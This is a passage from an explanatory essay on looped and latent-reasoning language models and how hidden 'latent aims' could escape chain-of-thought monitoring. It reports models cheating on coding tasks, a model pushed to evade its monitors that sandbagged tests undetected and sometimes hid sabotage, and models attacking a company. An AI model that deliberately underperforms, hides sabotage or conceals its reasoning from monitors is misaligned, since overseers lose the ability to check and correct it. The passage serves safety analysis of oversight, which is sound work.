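and the text and the weights would no longer determine it. In an ordinary model, every random draw leaves a token in the text, but this noise would leave no record unless the program saved it. If the program deleted the cache and rebuilt it with fresh noise, the agent might end up with a different aim, so the recomputation test could finally reveal something. Such a model could also choose a new secret number in every game, and a fork test would have to copy its cache as well as its text. Huginn's random starting vectors already introduce some noise of this kind, though its training should make the result depend little on them.

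Handing over the transcript also becomes less reliable. Without noise, a copy of the same model could recompute the missing vectors, but a different model would have to infer from the searches that the agent was avoiding certain airlines. Sending it the vectors would require training a map between the two models, as in SoftCoT, because the vectors would have a different effect on another set of weights.

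### Reading aims from written reasoning

Latent aims would matter most to developers who read a model's reasoning to check what it is trying to do. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one model to read the reasoning of another, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, and catch it cheating on coding tasks. This could be far more effective than checking only the second model's actions and outputs. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Kahn that written reasoning was one of the few ways to reconstruct how OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

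*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) argues that transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks because of the limits of their architecture. Coconut's method removes that need.

But written reasoning already leaves a lot out. In some cases, researchers could predict from a model's vectors whether it would call a tool before it had written any reasoning. Claude could also represent aquariums internally while copying an unrelated sentence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends monitoring written reasoning but accepts that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed.

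Korbak also wrote that models struggle to keep information out of their reasoning, even when instructed to. That seems to be changing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI saw no evidence of reasoning concealed inside ordinary-looking text.

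Looping may have little to do with this. Pachocki says the decline has causes other than changes in architecture, and Raschka suggests that Astra's reasoning may reveal less because it is shorter. But Astra's system card, which The Stack quotes, reports lower monitorability for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol "across most output token lengths", so shorter reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

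Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* argues that the important quantity is how many layers a model can run between written tokens. Suppose a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers to work out. A model with 100 layers has to write down intermediate results, which a monitor can read. A model that loops those 100 layers ten times can work out the plan without writing anything down, but so can a model with 1,000 separate layers, so on this view looping layers is no worse than building a model with proportionally more of them.

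This seems right about any one model, but a developer can raise the number of rounds much more easily than the number of layers. Huginn's operator only has to change a setting. Kahn quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, as warning that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't. More rounds don't automatically help, though. *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models*, a report by the company Digisensus on its own tests, found no gain from repeating layers in two Qwen models that had already been trained without repetition.

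A monitor can also read a looped model's predictions between tokens if training has prepared the model to stop after any round. A program can then run the closing layers after each round and see where further rounds changed the predicted word. One word per round reveals much less about an aim than a paragraph of reasoning, but Coconut's training doesn't give its vectors even that link to words. To find an aim in Coconut's vectors, a developer would need classifiers like those Taufeeque and colleagues used to read a Sokoban network's plans, and would have to test the classifiers by editing the vectors.
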